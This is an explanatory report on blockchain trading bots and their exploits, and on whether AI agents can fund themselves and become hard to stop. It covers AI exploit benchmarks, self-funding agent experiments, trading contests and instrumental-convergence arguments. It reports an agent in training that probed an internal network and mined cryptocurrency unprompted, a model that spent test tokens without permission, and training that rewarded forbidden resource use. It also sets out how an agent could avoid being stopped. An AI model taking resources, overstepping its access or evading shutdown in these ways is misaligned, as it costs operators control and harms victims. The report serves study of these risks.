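In June an attacker exploited the bot's rules for finding profit. A contract can take tokens from a wallet only if the owner has approved it, up to a set amount, and the approval lasts until the contract uses it or the owner cancels it. A trading bot gives such approvals constantly. Over several weeks the attacker created 66 fake tokens that imitated USDC, USDT and WETH (a form of ether that trades like other tokens). The attacker also set up pools in which the fakes appeared to offer an arbitrage profit.

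The bot made money on the bait trades. In one early trade, it put in 0.602 WETH and got back about 0.603. Small trades like this used up the approvals, as a normal trade would. In later, larger trades, the attacker's contracts paid the bot its profit but left the approvals open. Blockaid counted 423 approvals in 42 transactions, with amounts that rose from 0.007 to about 92 WETH. On 20 June, the attacker used all the open approvals in a single transaction and took 1,474.58 WETH, 2.87 million USDC and 2.04 million USDT. The attacker then exchanged the stablecoins, which their issuers could have frozen, for ether.

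Blockaid valued the loss at about $7.5 million, and no security company has traced a larger one. The figure of $15 million is less reliable because it comes from an account on X that uses the bot's name and offered a $1 million reward for the return of the money. The Block found no link between that account and the bot, and several analysts called the account an impersonator. It had changed its username eight times and had previously promoted a token.

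The bot signed every approval itself because its rules treated a profitable trade as worth repeating on a larger scale. Nobody stole a key or broke any encryption. An operator can prevent harmful approvals by allowing them only for contracts on a checked list, and Blockaid sells software that does this. A strict list would have cost this bot money, since part of its business was trading new tokens before others did.

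Attackers had set similar traps before, though for smaller sums. *MEV Is a Trap and the Smartest Bots Are the Prey*, a post on a forum for MEV researchers, estimates that searchers lost at least $2.76 million to them between 2021 and 2025. When another contract calls a bot's contract, a thorough check of the caller uses about 450 units of gas, the unit Ethereum uses to charge for computation. To save money, many of the victims used an 8-unit check that only establishes who started the transaction. A malicious token passes this check because the bot's own operator started the transaction in which the token's code runs.

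### The $25 million loss of 2023

In April 2023, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, made about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds. That is more than the $13.7 million that Luo and colleagues estimate all 605 sandwich bots earned in two years.

The brothers ran their own validator. According to prosecutors, they first offered trades as bait, and bots responded with bundles that would buy little-traded tokens before the bait trades and sell them afterwards. When it was the validator's turn to publish a block, it sent the relay a signed header with false values. Because of a bug, the relay released the block's contents too early. The brothers read the bots' trades and published a different block, in which they sold the same tokens to the pools right after the bots had bought. The bots were left with tokens they could hardly sell.

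Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and with conspiracies to commit wire fraud, launder money and receive stolen property. The jury deadlocked in November 2025. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, the government cannot appeal against an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury deadlocks.

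Clarke found that the brothers had not made a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. The relay's bug was central to this finding because, as *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains, the false values in the header had no effect on what the relay did. Clarke called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" in passages of the ruling quoted in *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026). Clarke also stressed that the ruling did not decide whether the brothers had acted morally or broken other laws.

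The brothers needed privileged access, because only a validator whose turn has come can replace a block. The attacker of 2026 needed only patience and a good understanding of the bot's rules. That attacker may be in a weaker legal position in one respect, because fake tokens named "Wrapped Ether" look more like a misrepresentation than the brothers' header, which deceived no one.

### Whether bots accumulate capital

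More than half of the bots that Luo and colleagues studied left some of their profit in their own contracts. The $7.5 million that jaredfromsubway.eth lost had been in its contract for use in trading. How much its operator had withdrawn over the years is unknown. These balances attract thieves, which gives operators a reason to move spare money elsewhere.

Most of these strategies, however, do not let the money compound, because a bot with twice the capital does not earn about twice as much. In the sandwich example with a 1% limit, the bot could use only 10,300 USDC, and another million would have earned it nothing, because the victim's trade limits the profit. A bot with more capital can target larger trades, but their number is limited and other bots bid for them too. Capital matters more in arbitrage with centralised exchanges, where a searcher has to hold tokens in two places, but returns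 still depend on how often prices diverge.

Any growth comes from the operator. About three quarters of the bots in Luo and colleagues' sample were contracts that only carried out orders, while a program on the operator's own computer chose the trades. The researchers also identified 452 bots that their operators had abandoned, most of them after a sharp fall in profits. The 83 owners who replaced a declining bot with a new one had an average profit margin of 1,108%, compared with 50.5% for owners who stayed with a single bot. Replacement may not explain the whole difference, because skilled owners are probably also quicker to replace their bots. Either way, a person had to carry the money and experience over from one bot to the next.

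Clever code helps bots earn more. Bots with disguised code, which rivals find harder to copy or attack, made 32.7% more on average than the others. Bots that recognised certain telltale transactions, such as a second attempt by someone whose trade had just failed, earned 26.3% more than bots that did not. In Wu and colleagues' data, smaller searchers often found better trades than the leaders. Those who specialised in little-traded tokens typically earned 0.2% to 1.2% per trade before paying builders, while nearly 90% of the leaders' trades earned less than 0.2%.

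The leaders still won, most likely because of their access to block builders. SCP and the builder beaverbuild belong to the same business, as do Wintermute and the builder rsync. Each trading firm paid its own builder nearly 90% of its revenue from trades in that builder's blocks. SCP's payments partly stayed within the same business, since beaverbuild made $66.7 million over the same period, far more than SCP kept as a searcher.

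Kayle, which is not known to share an owner with any builder, was a minor searcher until June 2024, when it began sending its best trades to the builder Titan. Both then grew, and on days when Kayle's trades in Titan's blocks made up a larger share of the market, Titan also built more of Ethereum's blocks, with a correlation of 0.74. Wu and colleagues suspect an exclusive deal, but say only the relays' records could prove it. By May 2026, according to Sarenche and Liu, Titan was building about half of all blocks.

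Speed matters too, but searchers buy some of it. A searcher connected to a builder can decide on a trade later than its rivals, using fresher prices. A newcomer with better code would still need a builder willing to include its trades, a stock of tokens and, for the most profitable kind of arbitrage, an account at a centralised exchange, which a person or company normally has to open.

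## Whether AI agents can fund themselves, and whether they try to

The operator of a blockchain bot pays for its server, replaces the bot when its profits fall, and decides what to do with the money. An AI agent that could pay its own bills would need much less from an operator. Most of the evidence on whether agents can do this comes from tests in which someone told them to make money. These tests measure whether an agent can make money but not whether it would try to without being asked, and an agent could do either without the other.

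### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding once its expected revenue covers its operating cost, including the cost of failed attempts. The failure rate can matter more than any other factor. Suppose a freelance job pays $100 and the agent delivers acceptable work one time in 40. Each attempt then earns $2.50 on average, so the agent can spend at most $2.50 per attempt without losing money. If it succeeded half the time, it could spend up to $50.

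In October 2025, a leading agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or roughly one project in 40, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects in fields such as game development and architectural design. Agents have become far more capable since then, so this score is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

Running costs can be very low. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, says its M2.5 model costs about one dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a week without a break. Qu and colleagues also cite a developer whose agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That income would just cover a week of running costs at MiniMax's rate, but the two figures come from different systems, and the developer reported the earnings in a LinkedIn post. Qu and colleagues point out that the field lacks good benchmarks that measure an agent's revenue and costs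 together.

Breaking even takes an agent from the first to the second of their four levels of independence.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's money, accounts and computers | The sponsor ends the process or withdraws its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money, buy services and cover its own costs | The hosting company closes its server or account |
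| 3. Replicating | Start copies of itself on other machines | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Self-sovereign | Also change its strategy, tools and code when conditions change | No single company or authority can do it alone |

Critics object that agents will cost more than they earn. Qu and colleagues accept this for the near term, but argue that an agent could cover its costs with one narrow line of work or occasional windfalls.

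### Theft in simulation

The largest sums AI agents have made in any test come from simulated theft. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, built SCONE-bench to measure how much money agents could steal from smart contracts. An agent gets a private copy of a blockchain, a contract's source code and an hour to find a flaw that lets it take funds. The researchers never used a live blockchain. They score the result in dollars, using the tokens' known prices.

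The benchmark consists of 405 contracts that real attackers stole from between 2020 and 2025. Together, ten models stole $550.1 million in simulated funds from 207 of them. These results are weak evidence about profit, because a real thief does not start with a list of contracts known to be vulnerable.

To include the cost of searching, the researchers ran GPT-5 in October 2025 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. GPT-5 found two flaws worth a total of $3,694, which was $218 more than the search cost. The more valuable flaw was worth about $2,500, so the search would have lost nearly $1,000 if GPT-5 had found only that one. The $3,476 excludes the work of the people who built the system and picked the contracts from more than nine million.

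Other people found the same flaws. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the funds in one contract, an anonymous outsider recovered the money and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the other flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

Agents have since become much better at this. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, tested Anthropic's models on 12 thefts reported after January 1, 2026, too recent to be in the models' training data. Each model had eight tries at each contract, and the researchers counted the best one. Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulation and was the only model to succeed against every contract. The next best model took about $20 million. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, the simulated takings have doubled with every 0.7 months between release dates.

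The $35 million does not predict what an agent could earn in a month or a year. The researchers chose contracts that human attackers had already robbed, so the agents didn't have to search through sound contracts or find a flaw before someone else did. A flaw can usually be exploited only once. A few big targets also make up most of the totals. In the 2025 tests, two flaws accounted for 92% of the value in contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Every agent in those tests started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency. A real thief without that much could borrow some of it through flash loans, but would also have to get the stolen money past stablecoin issuers and exchanges that can freeze it.

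An agent could do without a steady income if it had one big success. Stealing $1 million would pay for 114 years of running an agent that costs $1 an hour, or more than a year of running one that costs $100 an hour. But the agent could run out of money while still looking for such an opportunity. With the 2026 models, theft looks like the most likely way for an agent to fund itself, though victims and the police would try to stop it.

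### Agents with bills to pay

Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network launched in December 2024, required each agent to pay for its own computing with money from a meme coin it issued, a token that people buy mainly to speculate. Each agent ran in a trusted execution environment. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token fell short for too long, for example 14 days, the agent was supposed to delete itself.

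Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the project for four months and interviewed two of its developers. Speculators rushed to buy the tokens of the first two offspring, Adam and Eve. But trading bots monitoring the wallets that paid for new launches bought up the initial supply of each new token within the same block. This left ordinary buyers with nothing and wiped out what the developers called Generation 1. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice after that.

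By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were gone. The original agent survived with $114,072 in its wallet, so it had apparently covered its costs for almost five months. Its income came from people betting on a novelty, as Truth Terminal's had, and it sold no service they would need again after the excitement passed. People also kept more control over the agent than the project's rules suggested. The developers had a kill switch, and the social network X could have suspended the account it used to find buyers.

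*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could support themselves without issuing a coin. It ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. The agents started with a balance of $600, which every language model call reduced, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead. None of them earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day.

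The agents earned their first income on day 85, when a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays by an agent called sami. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and others ran websites and posted on X, but hardly anyone paid for any of it.

The researchers caused some of the waste. At first they woke an agent every five minutes, and it spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The agents also had trouble with websites where new users have to give phone numbers and solve puzzles meant to keep software out. People opened accounts for the agents, repaired faults and made changes that the agents asked for.

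Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model that solves a given problem well is much worse at finding the problems it would have to solve to survive. Agents might be able to earn more than they did in this experiment, because they ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have surpassed, and because the researchers didn't tell them to make money but left them free to write, compose and chat.

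### Trading contests between language models

In live trading contests, the instruction is simply to make money. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that the first season began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days. Six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency futures, which let traders bet much more money on a price than they have. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reports the results.

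| Model | Profit or loss on $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 |

Together the six models lost 28% of the money in their trading accounts, not counting the cost of running the models. Each model made a decision every two or three minutes, or roughly 10,000 decisions over the whole period. If each decision had cost five cents to run, DeepSeek would have made no profit.

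One trade shows how much risk the models took. With about $10,300 in its account, Claude bet some $67,000 on a rise in bitcoin. It reviewed the position every couple of minutes for almost 16 hours, until the price reached Claude's target. The trade made about $1,800, but Claude still finished the contest with a heavy loss.

No person approved the trades, but Nof1 had already chosen the market data, limited the models to six cryptocurrencies and revised the instructions many times, according to its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Each model decided what to buy or sell, how much, and when to get out. Nof1 found that seemingly trivial changes to the wording of a prompt could considerably change how a model traded. It also warned that the contest was too short and too small to identify the best trader. Qwen made the largest profit both in this contest and in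 HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, a test in live currency markets, but two short tests are not enough to separate skill from luck.

The models did no better in later contests. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that Nof1 gave eight models $10,000 each in four competitions to trade US technology shares for two weeks. They lost about a third of the money overall, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 had the best result with 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told reporters that language models "can't really make money by themselves" without sophisticated software and data around them, the kind of system Nof1 sells.

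The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 contests in financial markets. Each contest had at least one model that made money, which is likely to happen by chance when enough models take part. The median model made money in only two contests.

Public contests may understate how well AI agents can trade, because anyone with a profitable agent has good reason to keep quiet about it. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, makes this point, although none of the AI trading bots he follows has shown a lasting advantage. The contests also tested whether models could predict prices. An agent could instead write an arbitrage bot to trade for it, but the bot would have to compete with the searchers who already dominate arbitrage.

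### The argument that agents will want money

A bot that someone has told to make money shows nothing about whether an agent would seek money unasked. The main reason to expect it is instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable AI system would try to acquire resources whatever its purpose, unless its designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and gave it its name, because agents with very different goals would converge on the same means. The argument can be set out like this:

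1. The agent has goals, and chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve those goals.
2. Money, computing power and other resources would help with almost any goal.
3. The agent can see this, and can get resources for less than they are worth to it.
4. Nothing else that the agent values, and no outside control, outweighs the benefit.
5. So the agent will try to get resources, even though nobody asked it to.

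Many people doubt the first premise for language models because their behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt. The trading contests support this doubt. But an agent that works on one task for days and finds ways around obstacles is pursuing a goal for at least that long, even if it would act differently under another prompt.

The second premise is more plausible for some goals than for others. An agent trying to cure a disease could use any amount of money, but one fixing a software bug has little use for a large sum. Defenders of the argument reply that extra resources could make success slightly more certain, for example by paying for another round of tests. That reply works only if the agent cares about tiny improvements and never considers the job finished.

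Mathematical work gives the premise some support. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many simplified decision problems, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps more options open. But the theorem applies to perfect strategies and counts all possible goals, whereas training produces imperfect agents whose goals are far from a random sample. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would be inclined towards choices that leave less to chance and give them more choices later, but he did not find a general inclination to acquire resources.

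The third premise depends on how capable the agent is. For an agent that can barely cover its costs, making money is harder than most of the tasks people give it, so a sensible agent would just do the task. This objection gets weaker as agents improve. If an agent could take $1 million in an afternoon, getting money would be a quick way to make many other tasks easier.

Developers try to make the fourth premise false through training and instructions. The default instructions in OpenClaw, the open-source agent software that OpenLife runs on, prohibit agents from pursuing self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition or power. Agents do not always follow instructions, though. The OpenAI model that spent a stranger's test tokens on transaction fees took them without permission because it needed them for its task. This is a small example of the behaviour Omohundro predicted, but the model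 used the tokens for that task rather than to build up a reserve.

### ROME

The most widely reported case of an agent seeking money unasked involves ROME, a model that a team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained to write software and carry out other long tasks. The team describes the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper mostly about training methods. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the incident to a wide audience in March 2026. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked it to the warnings about instrumental convergence.

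Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from a research team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the company's internal network. Some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins. The researchers first suspected a faulty network setting or an intruder, but the violations came back at irregular intervals over several runs. They compared the alert times with their own records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. They then found in the logs that the agent itself had started the actions that triggered the alerts.

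In one case, the agent opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address. The researchers also write that processors intended for training were used to mine cryptocurrency. No task prompt asked for the connection or the mining, and the tasks did not require either.

The team observed these events but inferred their explanation. The researchers call them "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The phrase leaves unclear whether the mining served some further purpose, as "instrumental" suggests, or none, as "side effects" suggests. The team doesn't quote the agent's reasoning, which might have resolved the ambiguity.

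The team also doesn't say how much the agent mined or which wallet the coins were meant for. If the agent had created the wallet and kept the private key, it was acquiring money it could spend. But if the address came with mining software that someone else had written, the agent was making money for a stranger, perhaps without knowing it.

The model involved may not have been ROME. The account appears in the part of the paper about preparing training data, much of which the team produced by having several language models attempt practice tasks. But the account also refers to reinforcement learning, which came later and involved ROME itself.

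One possible explanation is that the agent came across a mining program in the public software repositories and developer forums that its practice tasks drew on. In June 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity agency warned that malicious add-ons for AI agents can trick users into running mining software (Chang, 2026, *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*). The warning shows how an agent could end up mining without wanting money, though it is not evidence about ROME. An employee could also have been mining in secret, but that fits less well with logs in which the agent starts the actions.

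ROME is therefore weak evidence that the agent was trying to make money, but good evidence that an agent in training can misuse its operator's computers and that the people training it may first learn of this from a firewall alert.

### Rule-breaking that training rewards

An agent can learn to take resources without reasoning that they would be useful. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes controlled tests in which researchers rewarded agents for the amount of work they completed. In one task, an agent could get more done by using resources without permission. Training made the agents more productive with or without restrictive rules, but under those rules it also sharply increased violations that raised the reward. The extra work was real, and the agents did some of it with resources they were not allowed to use.

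On some tasks, the trained agents broke rules that the original model had never broken in the recorded runs. The rates are rough because they come from 48 attempts in each setting. If breaking a rule increases the reward and isn't penalized, training makes the agent more likely to break it.

This mechanism doesn't explain ROME's mining very well. The mining took processors away from training and did nothing for the agent's tasks, and the Alibaba team doesn't suggest that it increased the reward. The mechanism is more worrying for agents that companies train on business results. An agent rewarded for profit could learn to use other people's money or accounts whenever that raised the profit, even without a general desire for resources.

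### Behaviour under scarcity

Simulated economies let researchers change what agents are told separately from what happens to them. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put six agents, using GPT or DeepSeek models, in each of 24 small worlds that lasted up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day to stay in the world and 0.08 for each call to its model, and dropped out when it had none left. Whoever solved the three daily cybersecurity puzzles earned 14, 22 and 34 units for them. The agents could send messages, vote and give each other energy, but had no instructions about how to treat one another.

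Most agents could not support themselves even here. In the 12 main worlds they earned 944 units, about a quarter of what they used. Each day's puzzles were worth 70 units in total, more than the roughly 29 that six agents needed to run, but the agents solved too few of them.

In the main worlds, the agents transferred energy to each other 86 times, and 30 of these transfers kept alive an agent that did not have enough energy for its next daily charge. Zhang and Shang then removed the instruction to survive from four worlds, and the agents went on rescuing each other about as often as before. In four other worlds, the researchers let agents carry on after running out of energy, and the number of transfers fell to one, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered. The agents were evidently responding to the shortage itself, without needing an instruction to survive.

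This gives some support to the idea that agents will pursue resources when they need them, but the worlds offered little to do except work, trade and hold elections. The agents also kept competing for the puzzles after energy had lost its value. They promised each other access to tasks 36 times and held 89 contested elections for the job of assigning work. Zhang and Shang interpret this as a struggle to control scarce work. A more mundane explanation is that companies train these models to complete tasks, so the models look for tasks even without a reward.

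In an earlier simulation that Masumori and colleagues cite, agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned task and even attacked competitors.

OpenLife came closer to testing motive in the real world. In late April 2026 the researchers deleted OpenClaw's rule against self-preservation and resource acquisition and told the agents they were artificial life living in the real world. The agents then did much more on their own initiative. The researchers were changing other parts of the system at the same time, so they cannot say how much of the increase came from the change in instructions.

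As of mid-June, Masumori and colleagues had not seen any of the agents try to seize resources or escape their controls. This counts against the idea that any agent with a reason to keep running will grab whatever it can. But people monitored the agents, controlled their budgets and could stop them at any time. The agents were also bad at making money, so their behavior is only weak evidence of what an agent that could easily steal a million dollars would do.

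## What makes a running agent hard to stop

The OpenLife agents were easy to stop. Other programs have run for years although governments, victims or even their own creators wanted them to stop. Four different things can keep such a program going:

- Nobody can stop it, because no person or company has the power to change it or switch it off.
- Somebody could stop it, but nobody knows who, so a court or regulator has no one to order.
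- Stopping it would do too much harm to people who have done nothing wrong.
- It finishes what it is doing before anyone can step in.

The remedies differ. Detective work helps against an anonymous operator, but it does nothing about a contract that even its author cannot change.

### The DAO

Smart contracts are the usual example of programs that nobody can stop, and the best-known exception is a fund called The DAO. In spring 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million and about a seventh of all the ether in existence. Members could leave with their share, but the contract paid them before reducing their balance. On 17 June an attacker used a contract that responded to each payment by requesting another, and took 3.6 million ether within hours. The fund's rules prevented anyone from spending money withdrawn in this way for about four weeks.

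The fund's creators had no way to shut it down. Volunteers used the same flaw as the attacker to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach. Ethereum's developers then proposed that miners, who maintained the ledger at the time, refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ether. The developers dropped the plan when researchers showed that anyone could have used it to swamp the miners with unpaid work.

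Finally, the developers released a version of Ethereum's software that included a one-off exception. On 20 July it moved the fund's ether, including the stolen part, to a new contract where token holders could claim their money back. The theft stayed in the ledger's history, but the software changed the balances as if the theft had failed. In a vote beforehand, about 87% of the ether cast was in favour, though the voters held less than 6% of all ether. The change took effect because most miners, exchanges and users installed the new software. Those who refused kept running the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money.

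No single person could stop the contract, but most of the network acting together could. Its members had four weeks to agree and knew exactly where the stolen ether was, and many had money in the fund.

In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit, and some people called for another rewrite of Ethereum's ledger. Ethereum's developers could still have written the software to do this, but they rejected the idea. The hackers could move the ether immediately, and by then other people's loans, trades and stablecoin payments were so entangled on the ledger that undoing the theft would have done too much harm to bystanders.

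### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, which launched on Ethereum in 2019, is a mixer, a service that hides where money came from. Someone deposits a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, in a smart contract that pools it with other people's deposits, and receives a secret code. Whoever has the code can later withdraw 100 ether to a new address. When thousands of people have deposited the same amount, it is very hard to link the new address to the one the deposit came from.

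The developers could update the pool contracts until 2020, when they gave up that power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. This made at least twenty contracts permanently unchangeable. The developers also set up an organisation of token holders, but its members can vote only to start new projects and alter optional features, not to change or close the pools.

In August 2022 the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2022), in *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash*, put the amount laundered through the mixer at more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus. The $7 billion is close to the total that had passed through the mixer, including lawful money.

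The sanctions affected the people and companies around the contracts. The project's website went offline, the code-hosting site GitHub removed its pages, and use of the mixer fell sharply. By late 2022 most Ethereum blocks came through relays that left out transactions with the sanctioned addresses. Those transactions still went through, but they took longer because they had to wait for a validator that didn't use such a relay.

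Six users sued, including Tyler Almeida, who had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers. In November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled in their favour. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. Writing for the court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) held that the unchangeable contracts were not property and described the software as "unownable, uncontrollable, and unchangeable". A lower court had compared the contracts to vending machines, but the appeals court rejected this comparison because, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), a vending machine has an owner.

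The ruling concerns the wording of a 1977 statute, which Willett suggested Congress might update, so a new law could still ban the use of such contracts. The court's reasoning also seems not to apply to projects whose operators keep some control over the service, as the law firm BCLP points out many token-holder organisations do. Operators who want to avoid sanctions therefore have a reason to give up control, and with it the ability to fix or stop what they have built.

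The government did not appeal. On 21 March 2025 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list (OFAC, 2025) but kept Roman Semenov, one of the founders, on it (Blockhead, 2025).

Governments have also prosecuted the developers:

- A New York jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to operate a money transmitting business. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, said the business had moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds. The jurors could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion.
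- A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering in May 2024. The Record reports that he has appealed.
- US prosecutors charged Semenov together with Storm in August 2023, and the case against him is still open.

Storm's retrial on the two undecided charges is due to begin on 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). He could face up to 40 years in prison if convicted. As of late August 2026, the judge had not ruled on his September 2025 request for an acquittal. His lawyers cite a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for its customers' music piracy. Crypto Valley Journal reports that members of Congress introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect developers from prosecution over code that others misuse.

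Tornado Cash's pools would keep working even if every developer went to prison. Prosecution can discourage people from building the next mixer, and sanctions can scare off users and the businesses that serve them, but both also affect lawful users like Almeida. Willett cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 was tied to laundering, so most of it was not known to be criminal. Tornado Cash is therefore hard to stop both because nobody can switch it off and because measures that keep criminals away also keep lawful users away.

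### Bots with no known operator

The operators of sandwich bots can usually switch them off, but few people know who they are. Victims have instead tried to hide their trades by sending them through private channels or using blockchains without a public mempool. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on six blockchains over the three years to June 2026. To avoid counting ordinary trading, they included only bots that had made at least 100 sandwich attacks on supposedly protected trades, most of them profitable. They found 28.0 million attacks by these bots on Solana and 30,607 on Ethereum, but none on Arbitrum or Monad.

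Seven bots carried out all the Ethereum attacks. Of the first six, two were active in the second half of 2024 and four from August 2025. In each period, every switch from one bot to the next happened within a single week. Heimbach and colleagues attributed all seven bots to a single entity, based on similarities in their code and the record of who had deployed them. They could not connect the bots to a person or company that anyone could take to court.

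The bots changed their methods as well as their addresses. Many of their victims had used order-flow auctions. These services show searchers some details of a private trade so that they can bid to trade after it and share the profit with the user. In 2024, most known victims came from two services that each hide part of the information, but a searcher who reads both can learn more than either is meant to reveal. By late 2025, many came from a service that shows approved searchers the whole trade. Heimbach and colleagues conclude that the entity adapts to changes in these services, though their records are incomplete and do not prove where it got its information.

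Solana has no public mempool, and each trade goes directly to the next few validators. But software from the company Jito let searchers see some trades before they took effect, until Jito closed this feed in March 2024. Over the next 19 months, organisations that direct investors' money to validators withdrew it from those they believed were helping attackers.

| Period on Solana | Attacks per day | Bot's trades right next to the victim's | Bot's trades in different blocks |
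|---|---|---|---|
| Jito's feed open (from July 2023) | 9,000 | 54% | 39% |
| Feed closed (from March 2024) | 28,000 | 87% | 13% |
| First validators lose support (from June 2024) | 46,000 | 84% | 15% |
| More lose support (from February 2025) | 26,000 | 18% | 79% |
| Third round (from October 2025) | 20,000 | 1% | 96% |

After the first withdrawals of support in June 2024, there were 46,000 attacks a day. That number later fell by more than half, but the attacks did not stop. Once fewer validators were helping, the bots more often placed their two trades in separate blocks. The victims also became more concentrated among users of a few trading apps. One of these apps, Axiom, had marked 98.5% of its sandwiched trades with a setting meant to prevent front-running, but the setting works on only one of the routes a trade can take to a validator.

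People were responsible for this adaptation. Heimbach and colleagues refer to entities and operators, and nothing in their data suggests that a bot redesigned itself. A deployed contract does not create its own successor, so someone had to deploy each of the seven Ethereum bots. On Solana, 8,631 bots carried out the attacks, and part of the change probably came from new operators starting as those with outdated methods dropped out. The protections failed to end the attacks because skilled people had a financial reason to keep looking for gaps. The Solana attacks made $345 million after fees, while the entity on Ethereum made only about $255,000.

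The organisations on Solana pressured validators because they could not reach the bots' owners. An investigator facing an anonymous AI agent could similarly look for a company that the agent depends on and pressure it.

### When speed matters

A program that moves money within seconds can finish before anyone objects. The thief who robbed jaredfromsubway.eth emptied the bot's contract in one transaction and exchanged the stablecoins before their issuers froze them. The DAO's attacker also moved quickly, but the waiting period gave everyone else a month to respond. A delay on large withdrawals, set up in advance, can give people the same chance, but it also slows down honest users.

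Speed can help a trading bot beat other traders, but it doesn't explain why the bot is still running months later. Tron, another blockchain, processes trades in order of arrival, and its operators say this blocks about 98% of front-running. But Heimbach and colleagues found 38,567 sandwich attacks there by 12 bots, which made a profit on 74% to 96% of their attempts. They think it plausible that the bots see a trade coming and get their own trade to the block producer before it, though the data cannot confirm this. If so, the bots were beating other traders by fractions of a second. The busiest bot had been active since August 2024, so anyone who wanted to shut it down had nearly two years to do so.

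The changes in tactics on Ethereum and Solana took weeks or months because people had to notice a problem and write new code. Qu and colleagues expect their most independent agents to propose, test and deploy such changes themselves, and to undo them if results get worse. An agent that could do this reliably might adapt faster than exchanges and validators can agree on a response. That is still a prediction, and Qu and colleagues warn that self-modifying agents often lose abilities they had before.

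### New harms, or old ones with a new executor

Marino and Juels argue that giving AI agents access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates kinds of harm that would not arise if the agents had only ordinary money. In their hypothetical example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. They distinguish three kinds of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

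Autonomy means nobody can easily halt or reverse what the agent does. A bank could freeze the proceeds of an ordinary pyramid scheme, but an agent running one on a blockchain can keep collecting money if it avoids exchanges and other businesses with controls. The scheme's smart contract can go on attracting victims after the agent is gone.

Anonymity may prevent investigators from connecting the scheme to a particular agent, or even from telling that an agent is behind it. They would then not know what to shut down or how many similar schemes exist. An agent raising money through normal trading might not attract attention at all.

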